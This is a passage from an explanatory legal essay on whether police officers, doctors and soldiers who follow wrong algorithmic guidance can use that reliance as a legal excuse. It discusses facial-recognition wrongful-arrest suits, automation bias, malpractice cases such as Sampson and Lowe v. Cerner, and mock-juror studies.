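# Reliance on algorithmic guidance as a legal excuse for frontline operators

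## What counts as relying on an algorithm, and what a legal excuse does

Doctors, soldiers, police officers and judges now make many decisions after seeing a software prediction or recommendation. They are free to reject it, and the law generally treats the decision as theirs. When they follow software that is wrong and somebody gets hurt, a court or a disciplinary board may have to decide whether having followed it counts in their favour. No single legal doctrine covers this situation. Malpractice law, the military law of orders and the rules on trusting advisers each provide part of an answer, and most of that answer predates the software.

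A federal lawsuit in Kentucky concerns a police detective's alleged reliance on an algorithm alone. In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of check fraud. According to Osorio's complaint, Detective Ryan Kilmer of the Florence Police Department had relied only on a facial recognition match. Osorio went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Kilmer, and in November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. In the ruling, described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

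Kilmer denies wrongdoing and no one has yet established any, though a judge at this early stage takes the complaint's allegations as true. According to the complaint, department policy treats a face match as a lead for investigators and never as proof of identity, so it would be hard for him to plead that his employer told him to trust it. Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had explained how he arrived at Osorio's name. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

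Should Kilmer, or a doctor or soldier in the same position, have a legal excuse because the software's guidance was wrong, and if so, under what conditions?

### Operators and the guidance they receive

The operator is the person who sees the algorithm's output and takes or approves the final action in an individual case. Kilmer is one. In a hospital, the operator may be a clinician who decides whether to admit a psychiatric patient after software estimates how likely the patient is to harm someone. In a criminal court, it may be the judge who sees a defendant's risk score and sets bail. The deployer is the hospital, police force or court system that gives the operator the software, and the developer is the company that built it.

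In the standard military example, from 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot air-defence system mistook a British military aircraft for an Iraqi missile. The crew had about a minute and could have overridden the system, but they trusted it and fired, partly because they lacked proper training, and both men aboard the aircraft died (Coco, 2023, *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*). The Patriot crew had to act for the weapon to fire. Other systems, such as the Phalanx gun that defends warships, can engage a target unless a human intervenes, so the operator's mistake in those cases is failing to intervene.

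A prediction is a weaker form of guidance than a recommendation, because it gives only a probability or a risk category and leaves the operator to decide what to do. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports a study by the economist Alex Albright that separated the two. Kentucky judges had long seen whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state legislature added a recommendation against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but recommended nothing for high-risk defendants. Just before the change, 90 percent of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, yet judges waived money bail in only 32 percent of those. Albright compared defendants who scored 13 points, the top of the moderate band, with those who scored 14, the bottom of the high band. After the law passed, lenient decisions rose by 50 percent for defendants who scored 13 and did not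 change for those who scored 14.

The predictions were the same as before, so something about the recommendation changed the judges' decisions. Albright thinks judges expected the legislature to share the blame if a released defendant went on to commit a crime. That is plausible, but the figures don't show the judges' reasons. Some may have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the public wanted.

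An employer's instruction to follow the software is different again. The output may be identical, but an operator who rejects it now also disobeys a superior. The instruction also gives the operator someone else to blame. By contrast, the Florence policy, as Osorio describes it, instructed officers not to treat the output as enough. Many workplaces fall between the two. They have no written instruction, but a clinician who overrides the software too often will have to explain it to a manager. How much choice such a clinician has is a question of fact that the wording on the screen will not settle.

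### What the operator stands to lose

A civil court can order damages to compensate the person harmed. A criminal court can punish, but for serious offences it normally needs proof of a guilty state of mind, often intention or recklessness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law*, a person is reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk. An employer or licensing body can impose professional discipline, from a reprimand to the end of a career, even if no one was harmed.

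One mistake can lead to any of these without the others. For example, under the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) facial recognition policy for police, a proven violation can be the basis only for internal discipline or criminal charges. An officer who broke that policy might lose their job, but the person arrested would need some other rule to sue under.

Claims for damages against doctors and drivers are mostly claims in negligence. The claimant must show that the operator owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the harm. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent person in the same role and circumstances. In medicine, it depends largely on what other doctors do. The test is objective, so an operator who sincerely believed the software still falls below the standard if a competent colleague would have checked its output.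 Causation can still help the operator, because skipping a check did not cause the harm if a proper check would also have missed the error.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. It depends on the employee's wrong, so if the operator committed none, the claimant has to allege some fault of the employer's own, such as poor training or a bad choice of software. Under American civil rights law, by contrast, a city is liable only for its own policies and customs, a rule set by the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Monell*. Claimants therefore tend to plead every theory they can. In a New York case on FindLaw, a database of court decisions, a man sued the city over his arrest on both theories. A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail after a false face match has sued both the detective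 and the city of Fargo for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

### Four ways to escape liability

"I followed the software" can mean at least four things in law, and everyday talk of an excuse runs them together.

A legal excuse can mean that there was no breach of duty because any competent person would have done the same. In the Fourth Circuit's *Angelo Jackson v. Michael Carin* (2025), a case of ordinary mistaken identification, the appeal court sympathised with the man wrongly arrested but still found for the detective. The lower court had struck everything reasonably in dispute from the detective's affidavit, and what remained gave probable cause for the arrest. By contrast, an officer in a Nevada suit testified that an arrest on a face match required corroboration and that there was none, according to the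 complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. That testimony makes it very hard to argue that there was no breach.

In a criminal trial, the nearest equivalent is that the prosecution has failed to prove part of the offence. Coco considers this a real possibility for war crimes, because an operator who trusts a targeting system too much may lack the state of mind the crime requires. Oddly, if recklessness requires awareness of a risk, an operator who has stopped doubting the machine is in a better legal position than one who had doubts and fired anyway.

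A defendant who pleads justification admits that the act is of a kind the law normally forbids, but claims that it was permissible this time. Shooting down a real incoming missile is easy to justify. The plea is much harder when the guidance is wrong, because there is no missile, only a reasonable-looking report of one. Criminal lawyers have long disagreed about whether a mistaken belief can justify an act. Some make justification depend on the actor's reasons, others only on the facts. Berman (2003), in *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality*, argues that this dispute is really about policy and that analysing the concept of justification will not resolve it. If he is right, the Patriot crew's position depends on what rule we want for people who must act on instruments.

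In the strict sense, an excuse lets the person off but leaves the act wrong. *Four kinds of defences*, a University of Western Ontario lecture handout, summarizes the contrast with justification: "Actors are excused, actions are justified." On the usual view, an excused person acted wrongly but is not morally to blame. Berman prefers a purely legal account, on which an excused defendant has committed a crime but the court may not punish it. On either account, the operator could plead that firing was wrong, but that nobody could fairly have expected better of someone with that display, that training and one minute. Such excuses belong mainly to criminal law. Negligence has little room for them because its standard is objective, so in a civil suit the operator usually has to offer the same facts as evidence that there was no breach.

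Immunity bars liability for a class of people or acts regardless of how well the operator behaved, usually so that officials can do their jobs without fear of being sued. American judges have nearly absolute immunity, so a bail judge who follows a bad risk score will not pay damages for it. Police officers have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated clearly established law. Qualified immunity fits the definition a little awkwardly because a court must still ask how clear the law was, but an officer can behave unreasonably and keep the protection. Kilmer claimed it, and Meredith held that it does not shield him at this stage. The Fourth Circuit granted it to Carin as a separate ground, in addition to finding no violation.

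Which of these pleas succeeds also matters to other operators, the employer and the injured person. If a court finds no breach, later operators can take the same conduct to be acceptable, and the vicarious claim against the employer normally fails too. A court that accepts an excuse or applies an immunity does not approve the conduct, and the injured person may still be able to recover from the employer, although statutes differ on how far an employee's immunity extends.

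### Four outcomes and two override rates

Deference means acting as the guidance suggests, and an override means acting against it. Since the guidance may be right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator follows | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance right | Correct deference | Mistaken override |
| Guidance wrong | Mistaken deference | Correct override |

The Patriot crew made a mistake by deferring to the system. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, famously and correctly overrode one in 1983, when he judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not act on it.

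Some researchers also record what the person would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" only for people who had the right answer and changed it after receiving wrong advice. This narrower definition matters for causation, because the software's advice did not change the decision of a radiologist who would have missed the tumour anyway, whatever else the radiologist did wrong.

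Courts see a skewed sample of the four outcomes. McKay points out that everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases a defendant who then fails to appear, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared. Harsh errors, such as jailing someone who would have appeared, rarely lead to lawsuits, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how well operators oversee their software.

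Two rates are more informative: the share of wrong recommendations that operators override, which should be high, and the share of correct recommendations that they override, which should be low. Suppose software gives 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong.

| Operator | Wrong guidance overridden | Right guidance overridden | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 of 100 (0%) | 0 of 900 (0%) | 100 |
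| Checks selectively | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 40 + 45 = 85 |
| Overrides one in five at random | 20 of 100 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 80 + 180 = 260 |

The random overrider looks independent and does far more damage than the rubber stamp. In general, if a fraction *q* of the guidance is wrong, and operators override a share *w* of the wrong guidance and *r* of the right, human review reduces the number of errors only when *qw* > (1 − *q*)*r*. With a tenth of the guidance wrong, *w* has to be more than nine times *r*. With one percent wrong it has to be more than 99 times *r*, and the selective checker in the table, at 60 and 5 percent, would turn 10 errors per thousand into about 54. (This treats all errors as equally bad. If a mistaken deference does *k* times the harm of a mistaken override, multiply the left side by *k*, which for some medical and military decisions changes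 the answer completely.)

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether an operator judged the advice or merely followed it. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75 percent of the time. Participants responded appropriately, by following right advice or overriding wrong advice, in 61.8 percent of trials when they saw only the overall advice, and in 66.9 percent when they also saw explanations and a breakdown by type of input. They scored higher because they followed the advice more often, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. They would have scored 75 percent by following it every time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) likewise classifies going along with an accurate system as only compliance, even if the results are good.

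### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Coco distinguishes it from complacency, in which people assume that a system is working and stop watching it closely. In the experiments Coco reviews, people with a computer aid did better than people without one when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong, although they were free to ignore it. Pilots over-trusted systems for detecting engine fires even after being told that the systems could fail. Experts showed the bias too, and it was stronger when workload was higher and when the machine was more reliable. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, uses a harsher term, "cognitive surrender", in discussing police use of AI.

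The clause about available evidence matters legally. An operator who follows wrong guidance when no available evidence contradicts it has deferred mistakenly but has not shown bias, and often has not committed a breach either.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust that leads people to reject guidance they would do better to follow. Explanations do not reliably prevent it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work in which people kept rejecting a model's correct predictions even when they were given explanations. The same group can make both kinds of error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9 percent of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right. The rate at which they were misled passed 10 percent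 when several AIs agreed on the same wrong answer, which is a reason for caution about treating one program's output as corroboration of another's. Skill at answering the questions did not predict skill at using the AI, and one of the strongest teams erred by trusting it too little. The study did not test surgeons or detectives, but if the pattern holds in professional work, a standard of care based on what a competent doctor or officer would have done may not identify the people who are good at catching the software's mistakes.

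## Medical malpractice: following or rejecting decision support

### How courts fix the standard of care

Jurors can't tell on their own whether a competent doctor would have ordered another scan or chosen a different drug, so they rely mainly on other doctors, whom each side calls as expert witnesses to describe how practitioners in the defendant's field handle such patients. American courts typically compare the defendant with physicians of the same specialty and allow for the resources available, as Price and colleagues (2024) explain in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*. Most states apply a national standard, and some make more allowance for local practice.

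Doctors often disagree about treatment, and juries don't have to decide which treatment is better. Under the "respectable minority" rule, also called "two schools of thought", a doctor is normally not liable for following a practice that a respectable minority of the profession follows, even if most colleagues have abandoned it. A doctor can therefore normally ignore a new software tool for as long as enough respectable colleagues ignore it too.

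Software therefore enters the standard of care mostly through how doctors use it. Clearance by the Food and Drug Administration, a recommendation from a professional society or a practice guideline can speed this up, and Price and colleagues expect it to happen one application at a time. According to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), 81 percent of physicians in a 2026 American Medical Association survey used AI tools professionally, more than double the share in 2023. But that figure covers any professional use, such as drafting letters, while an expert witness would have to testify to the much narrower custom of accepting AI's diagnoses.

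### Oldrug and Newdrug

Price and colleagues use a hypothetical case to work out the consequences. A physician sees a new patient with chronic migraines and will prescribe one of two drugs. Oldrug is the standard of care and has moderate side effects. Newdrug is a drug for cancer patients that regulators have not approved for migraine. Observational studies suggest that it may reduce migraines dramatically, but its side effects can be severe, so the profession discourages prescribing it for migraine. An AI system in the patient's electronic record recommends one of the drugs. For simplicity, Price and colleagues assume that the right drug heals the patient and the wrong one injures them.

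| Scenario | Software recommends | Right drug for this patient | Physician prescribes | Patient | Physician liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oldrug | Oldrug | Oldrug (follows) | Healed | No |
| 2 | Oldrug | Oldrug | Newdrug (overrides) | Injured | Probably |
| 3 | Oldrug | Newdrug | Oldrug (follows) | Injured | Probably not |
| 4 | Oldrug | Newdrug | Newdrug (overrides) | Healed | No |
| 5 | Newdrug | Newdrug | Newdrug (follows) | Healed | No |
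| 6 | Newdrug | Newdrug | Oldrug (overrides) | Injured | Probably not |
| 7 | Newdrug | Oldrug | Newdrug (follows) | Injured | Probably |
| 8 | Newdrug | Oldrug | Oldrug (overrides) | Healed | No |

The physician probably has to pay only in scenarios 2 and 7, where she gave Newdrug to a patient and it harmed them. She overrode the software in one and followed it in the other, but that makes no difference. You can predict every entry in the last column from the prescription and the result, without knowing what the software recommended.

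This gives the physician a strong incentive to prescribe the standard treatment even when the software is usually right. Suppose the software recommends Newdrug for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A physician who always follows it injures ten patients and is probably liable to all ten. A physician who prescribes Oldrug to everyone injures 90 and probably owes nothing, because Oldrug is the standard of care. The numbers are invented, but a physician who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would choose Oldrug unless the software were perfect.

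So the prudent course is to use AI to confirm what one would have done anyway. An earlier analysis, quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, called this the "safest" use from a liability perspective. Software used this way can still bring up the standard treatment faster and attach the relevant guidelines. But patients lose the benefit whenever the software finds something better than ordinary practice, and finding such improvements is presumably a large part of the reason for buying it.

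Real prescribing is more complicated than this. Doctors care about their patients, many injured people never sue, and the standard of care is seldom a single drug. If a respectable minority of doctors already prescribed Newdrug for migraine, scenario 7 would be safe whatever the software recommended. Juries may also depart from the doctrine. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

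Price and colleagues think that the answers in scenarios 6 and 7 are the most likely to change. Scenario 7 should change sooner. Once a respectable minority of doctors follows the software's recommendations, a physician who does the same can invoke the rule, even when the recommendation turns out to be wrong. Scenario 6 is harder to change, because the same rule protects physicians who stick to Oldrug until no respectable minority still practises that way. If this is right, there will be a long middle period in which the rule protects doctors whether they follow the software or ignore it. Before then, early adopters take a risk, because they depart from the standard of care before enough colleagues have joined them.

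Even after that, it is hard to imagine doctors having a duty to defer blindly to software. Price and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends a very high dose of thalidomide, a drug notorious for causing birth defects, to a pregnant patient with mild nausea. It is harder to decide how far a competent doctor must question a recommendation that looks sensible but whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Price and colleagues suggest that doctors might have to look at how the developer built and validated the system, and leave open who would supervise this.

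Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau worry that if the law pushes doctors to defer to software, doctors may eventually lose the skills they would need when the software's performance deteriorates, for example because the patient population has changed. Price and colleagues consider this unlikely in the foreseeable future, because the respectable minority rule lets doctors carry on without AI. That answers the worry about legal compulsion, but doctors who are free to work unaided may still get out of practice if they rarely do so.

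### Three lawsuits that left reliance undecided

When Price and colleagues wrote, no court had directly decided how an AI system changes the standard of care. The closest decisions concern older software. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some from outside medicine. The medical disputes involved software that manages care or resources, software that doctors consult about a patient, and software inside devices such as surgical robots and infusion pumps.

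Claimants struggled when they could not identify a specific design defect, because they had to show how and why the software had made an error, not just that it had. Proving that a doctor should have distrusted an output is also difficult, because a model can work well for some groups of patients and badly for others. Judges appeared not to distinguish AI from traditional software, so a ruling about a simple program could govern a far more complicated one. In the journal article behind the review, *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Mello and Guha call the signals from case law "somewhat faint".

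*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court decision available on FindLaw, is the case closest to this subject. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a heart clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic, which used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's office in Texas, where employees entered them into software that labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

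Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements came back as "normal". The report also listed his EKG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as normal, based on Saylor's own reading. Saylor reviewed the report, and a nurse practitioner then went through it with Sampson and, according to his mother, told him in substance that he had a clean bill of health. Seventeen days later he collapsed at home and died. A private autopsy found an arrhythmia caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition. Saylor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images themselves before the death.

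The experts called by Sampson's widow did not claim that the software had miscalculated. Jared Ellis, a family doctor, agreed that HeartWise was a screening programme and not meant as a full diagnostic work-up, but he doubted that the family would have understood the difference. Joseph Salloum, a cardiologist, testified that the programme was built for people in their fifties and looked for conditions that are very rare at 29. "This is not for Josh to go through," he said, and he blamed the clinic for enrolling him. Salloum also thought the EKG was too poor to interpret and would have repeated it, while Ellis thought it was readable and normal. The "normal" result may well have been correct for the limited screening HeartWise performed, but the family had come with a much broader question.

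The justices never decided whether the doctors could reasonably rely on it. The trial judge had dismissed every claim, including the negligence claims against Nixon, Saylor and their clinic, although those defendants had asked for judgment only on fraud. The Supreme Court revived the negligence claims for that reason. Two justices dissented from that decision because the widow had not first pointed out the mistake to the trial judge.

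The complaint in *Sampson* accused the doctors of misinterpreting the tests and failing to refer Sampson to a cardiologist, but the justices did not assess those accusations. The court did not hold that doctors must double-check software or that they may rely on it, so the case is not authority for either claim. In Mello and Guha's account, however, the case went ahead on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised an erroneous recommendation or reached the right decision independently.

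*Skounakis v. Sotillo*, a New Jersey appeal from March 2018, is more useful, though mainly on questions of evidence. According to *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (Weiss, 2018), Dr Sotillo prescribed Mrs Skounakis an unusual combination of drugs, phendimetrazine and liothyronine, for weight loss, and she died of a blocked coronary artery. Software from a company called Dr. G's had allegedly endorsed the combination. Her husband sued the doctor and the company. His expert, a cardiologist, thought the program should never have included the combination, because the drugs were well known to be harmful together. The trial judge excluded this testimony because the cardiologist was not a software expert, then gave judgment for both defendants.

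The appeal court reversed. The cardiologist objected to the drugs, and his clinical experience qualified him to do so whether or not he understood the program. The ruling spares a patient's family a potentially expensive second expert when their complaint is about the treatment. It also limits what the doctor can gain from blaming the software, since an unsafe prescription is just as unsafe when software suggests it. Weiss presumes that courts would hold Sotillo to a nondelegable duty (one she could not hand to anyone else) to exercise proper medical judgment. But the appeal was about who could testify and did not settle whether she had been negligent.

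A third dispute concerns a misleading display rather than a recommendation. In the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), the surgeon Alexandria Booth had removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea, and ordered continuous monitoring of his blood oxygen. On the order screen she selected "daily" and "once". Unknown to her, "once" moved the start time to 10:00 the next morning, while the screen still showed 4:34 that afternoon. The real start time appeared on a second list, in the last of 30 orders. She would have had to scroll across several screens to see it, but the software let her approve the whole list without scrolling. Taylor spent the night without continuous monitoring, and the next morning he stopped breathing and suffered brain damage.

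The malpractice suit against the hospital and Booth's employer settled, so no court ruled on whether Booth should have scrolled. Taylor's grandmother separately sued Cerner, the developer, for $50 million. The Fourth Circuit sent that claim back for trial, with one judge dissenting. The majority held that a jury could find the design defective. It also held that under Virginia law an injury can have more than one proximate cause, so the grandmother did not have to rule out every other cause. Other possible causes included a missed check of Taylor's vital signs, due at about 9:00. The opinion is unpublished and does not bind later panels, but it gives some reason to doubt that an operator's failure to check will automatically relieve the developer of liability.

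The judges in these three cases did not rule on the doctor's reliance because of a procedural mistake in one, a dispute about a witness in another and a settlement in the third. No ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have addressed the question either. The law firm HLC, in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, still finds little case law on duty of care, causation or the division of liability when patients blame an AI tool. Disputes may still have arisen without producing rulings, since most malpractice cases settle or otherwise end before a jury hears them.

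### Licences and warnings that leave the decision to the doctor

HeartWise defeated the negligence claim in *Sampson* partly because of its licence agreement. Under the agreement, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care" and remained free to practise medicine as before. The court concluded that the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing heart problems and deciding on a referral. HLC says such contracts can be a useful defence for developers, and advises them to make clear in marketing and training that AI tools do not replace independent medical decisions. Mello and Guha expect developers' liability to vary with the contract and the state.

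HeartWise was only partly protected from liability. In the opinion on FindLaw, the justices accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the measurements correctly and for having accurate protocols in its software. The widow lost this part of the case because she had neither alleged nor proved a mistake in either. HeartWise still had to face her fraud claim about the advertising on its website.

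The licence also fit the facts of the case. According to Saylor, HeartWise did not receive the ultrasound images, so it could not have diagnosed anything from them. The same clause would describe the division of labour much less accurately if the software read the image itself and reported a tumour. Courts might then give the clause less weight, although *Sampson* doesn't establish that they would.

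Drug manufacturers have a related protection, the learned intermediary doctrine. In almost every state, the maker of a prescription drug satisfies its duty to warn by giving the doctor an appropriate warning. Weiss asks whether a software company could use the same defence. The label for liothyronine carries a caution against using it for weight loss and a boxed warning against combining it with drugs like phendimetrazine. If Dr. G's recommendations came with an instruction to consult the labels, the company could argue that it had directed Sotillo to everything she needed to know. The New Jersey court did not address the point. The argument seems much weaker for an AI system whose failures nobody has catalogued, because the doctrine depends on a warning specific enough for the doctor to act on, and a reminder to use clinical judgment is too general for that.

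Both protections move responsibility towards the operator, who may have had no part in negotiating them. Hospitals have some power to resist because, according to Mello and Guha, they are in a buyer's market, with developers competing for contracts and patient data. A hospital can demand information about how the developer validated the model and insist on an indemnification clause that makes the developer pay for errors in the output and the hospital pay for misuse. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that some doctors want liability protection of their own.

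### The English test and statistically superior software

English courts also defer to professional opinion, but they may examine its reasoning. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctors gave him no relaxant drugs and did not restrain him. Medical practice varied at the time, and the defendants won. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), a child had died after a failure to intubate. The court found for the defendant but made explicit that the medical opinion must have a logical basis.

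A doctor can be found negligent even when professional opinion supports them. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites *Marriott*, a later case in which the decision not to refer a patient for further investigation was logically indefensible because it carried a small risk of very serious harm. So in principle, a group of English doctors who refused a proven diagnostic tool for no good reason could fail the test, however respectable they were. The American respectable minority rule, as Price and colleagues describe it, would protect such doctors for longer.

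Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require the use of demonstrably superior machines in some areas of diagnosis. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, denies that outperforming the average doctor is enough to create a duty to defer to software. Software that performs well in tests may not do so in hospitals, and she cites research in which hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. A system can also be better on average but worse for patients with rare conditions or from groups that are scarce in its training data, and a doctor treating one of those patients would be wrong to defer to it because of its average performance.

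She also argues that a system which outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the defendant, so a claimant would have to show that its superiority was decisive for the particular doctor and patient. This fits awkwardly with negligence law's objective standard, which makes no allowance for mediocre diagnosticians. An unusually good diagnostician might justify overriding the system by pointing to their own record. For other doctors, the argument seems to concern causation more than breach.

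Berz thinks a duty to follow AI can arise under certain conditions. The use must be lawful and suit the patient. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, must have endorsed the system, or the profession must generally accept it. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made the recommendation. If these conditions are met, a doctor who departs from the recommendation should have a reason, such as evidence of bias in the training data or a patient outside the range the developer designed the system for. She writes that "mere unease" will not suffice as a reason for not using an endorsed tool at all.

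The requirement of an intelligible explanation is the condition most open to challenge. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials because they trust the regulator's standards for safety and effectiveness. Berz replies that AI validation does not yet offer comparable assurance. That is a good reason to improve validation, but it suggests that explanations are a substitute for validation and might become unnecessary as it improves. They may also be a poor substitute, since in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* they were associated with more deference but no better judgment of the advice. Berz accepts that explanation tools can overwhelm doctors. A court that gives explanations too much weight could reward deference that only looks reasoned.

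Her account of when following AI is negligent is easier to accept. Relying on a system that NICE recommends is reasonable at first sight. The doctor loses that protection by using the system outside its intended scope, overlooking its known limitations or ignoring clinical evidence that contradicts it. When the consequences are grave and the system gives no discernible reason for its output, the doctor may have to investigate further by conventional means. If an examination or laboratory test independently confirms the output, the doctor can reasonably rely on it even if nobody can explain it. These rules would have given the *Sampson* court a definite standard to apply. According to Salloum's evidence, the clinic used a programme for people in their fifties on a man of 29, and the accuracy of the label hardly mattered.

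The outcome of some of these cases could depend on records. English courts may draw an inference against a party who had a duty to keep evidence and failed to. In *Keefe*, the court looked more favourably on the claimant's evidence because the employer had not carried out compulsory noise assessments. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court declined to draw an inference from a missing call log because no one had a duty to preserve it. Berz would extend the principle to clinics that delete an AI system's outputs or keep no note of how the doctor weighed them. A doctor with a good reason for an override would therefore benefit from recording it at the time.

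### When rejecting AI could become negligent

Breast screening is a plausible early setting for a duty to use AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

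This is strong evidence for offering AI-supported screening, but much weaker evidence against a radiologist who has looked at the software's output and disagrees. The 80.5 percent figure is for radiologists and software working together, so it includes the effect of any output the radiologists rejected. Evidence about AI on its own is mixed. AJMC (2026), a news service on managed care, reports that AI systems working alone have found a smaller share of cancers than either one or two radiologists, while Berz cites a 2020 study in which Google Health's system outperformed human experts. A court should therefore look for different evidence depending on whether a radiologist refused to use the software at all or considered its output and overrode it.

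Clinicians who override a flag after considering it will often be right, because most flags can be false when a disease is rare. Berz gives the example of a test that detects 90 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 9 percent of healthy women, in a population where 1 percent have cancer. Out of 10,000 women, the test flags 90 of the 100 who have cancer and 891 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Only 90 of the 981 flagged women, about 9 percent, have the disease. A radiologist who dismissed every flag would be right about ten times out of eleven but would miss every cancer the test had found.

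The law can sensibly demand a further check here. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*, or *B* < *PL*. English courts weigh similar considerations without using the formula. If *P* is about 0.09 and the further check would find the cancer, skipping it is unreasonable whenever its burden is less than about 9 percent of the loss from a missed cancer. An extra scan will usually pass that test easily, but major surgery based on the flag alone would not. A radiologist can therefore be negligent for ignoring a flag without having a duty to accept it as a diagnosis.

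A patient whose cancer a clinic missed without AI would also have to prove causation, and the trial's averages would not be enough. The pairs of radiologists missed 26.2 percent of cancers, and the radiologists with AI missed 19.5 percent. If AI-supported reading finds every cancer that an unaided pair would find, it would also have caught about a quarter of those the pairs missed (6.7 of 26.2 percentage points). A claimant normally needs to show a probability above one half. The real share could be higher, since the two methods may catch partly different cancers. The trial could not measure that overlap because it assigned each woman to one method. Running the software on the patient's original images would be far better evidence, if the clinic has kept them.

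England and the United States would probably develop a duty to use AI in different ways. In England, a NICE recommendation could largely establish the duty, since a clinic that departed from it would have to explain why. In the United States, an endorsement would help persuade experts and their colleagues, but clinics that read mammograms without AI would remain fairly safe from liability until they no longer counted as a respectable minority.

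Scans that the software clears raise a difficult liability question. In interim results from the Swedish trial, radiologists' reading workload fell 44 percent, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the full results. Radiologists save that time by looking less closely, or less often, at images that seem low-risk. Berz warns that tools for sorting the queue do not absolve a doctor of responsibility for missed findings. But if a court required radiologists to reread every cleared scan as carefully as if they had no software, most of the saving would disappear, and clinics would have less reason to adopt a system that finds more cancers.

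## How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Courts have ruled so rarely on reliance that the best evidence of how a malpractice trial might go comes from experiments in which members of the public judge a doctor in an invented case. Even when a claim settles, the two sides bargain based on what a jury would probably have done, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer point out in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Expectations about liability also reach doctors who are never sued, through insurers, hospital policies and professional guidance, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists reported concern about their legal position when they override the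 tool.

### Advice about a chemotherapy dose

In March 2020 Tobia and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. They analysed 1,356 responses; most of the people they excluded had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read one version of a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system, Oncology-AI, recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a high score favours the doctor.

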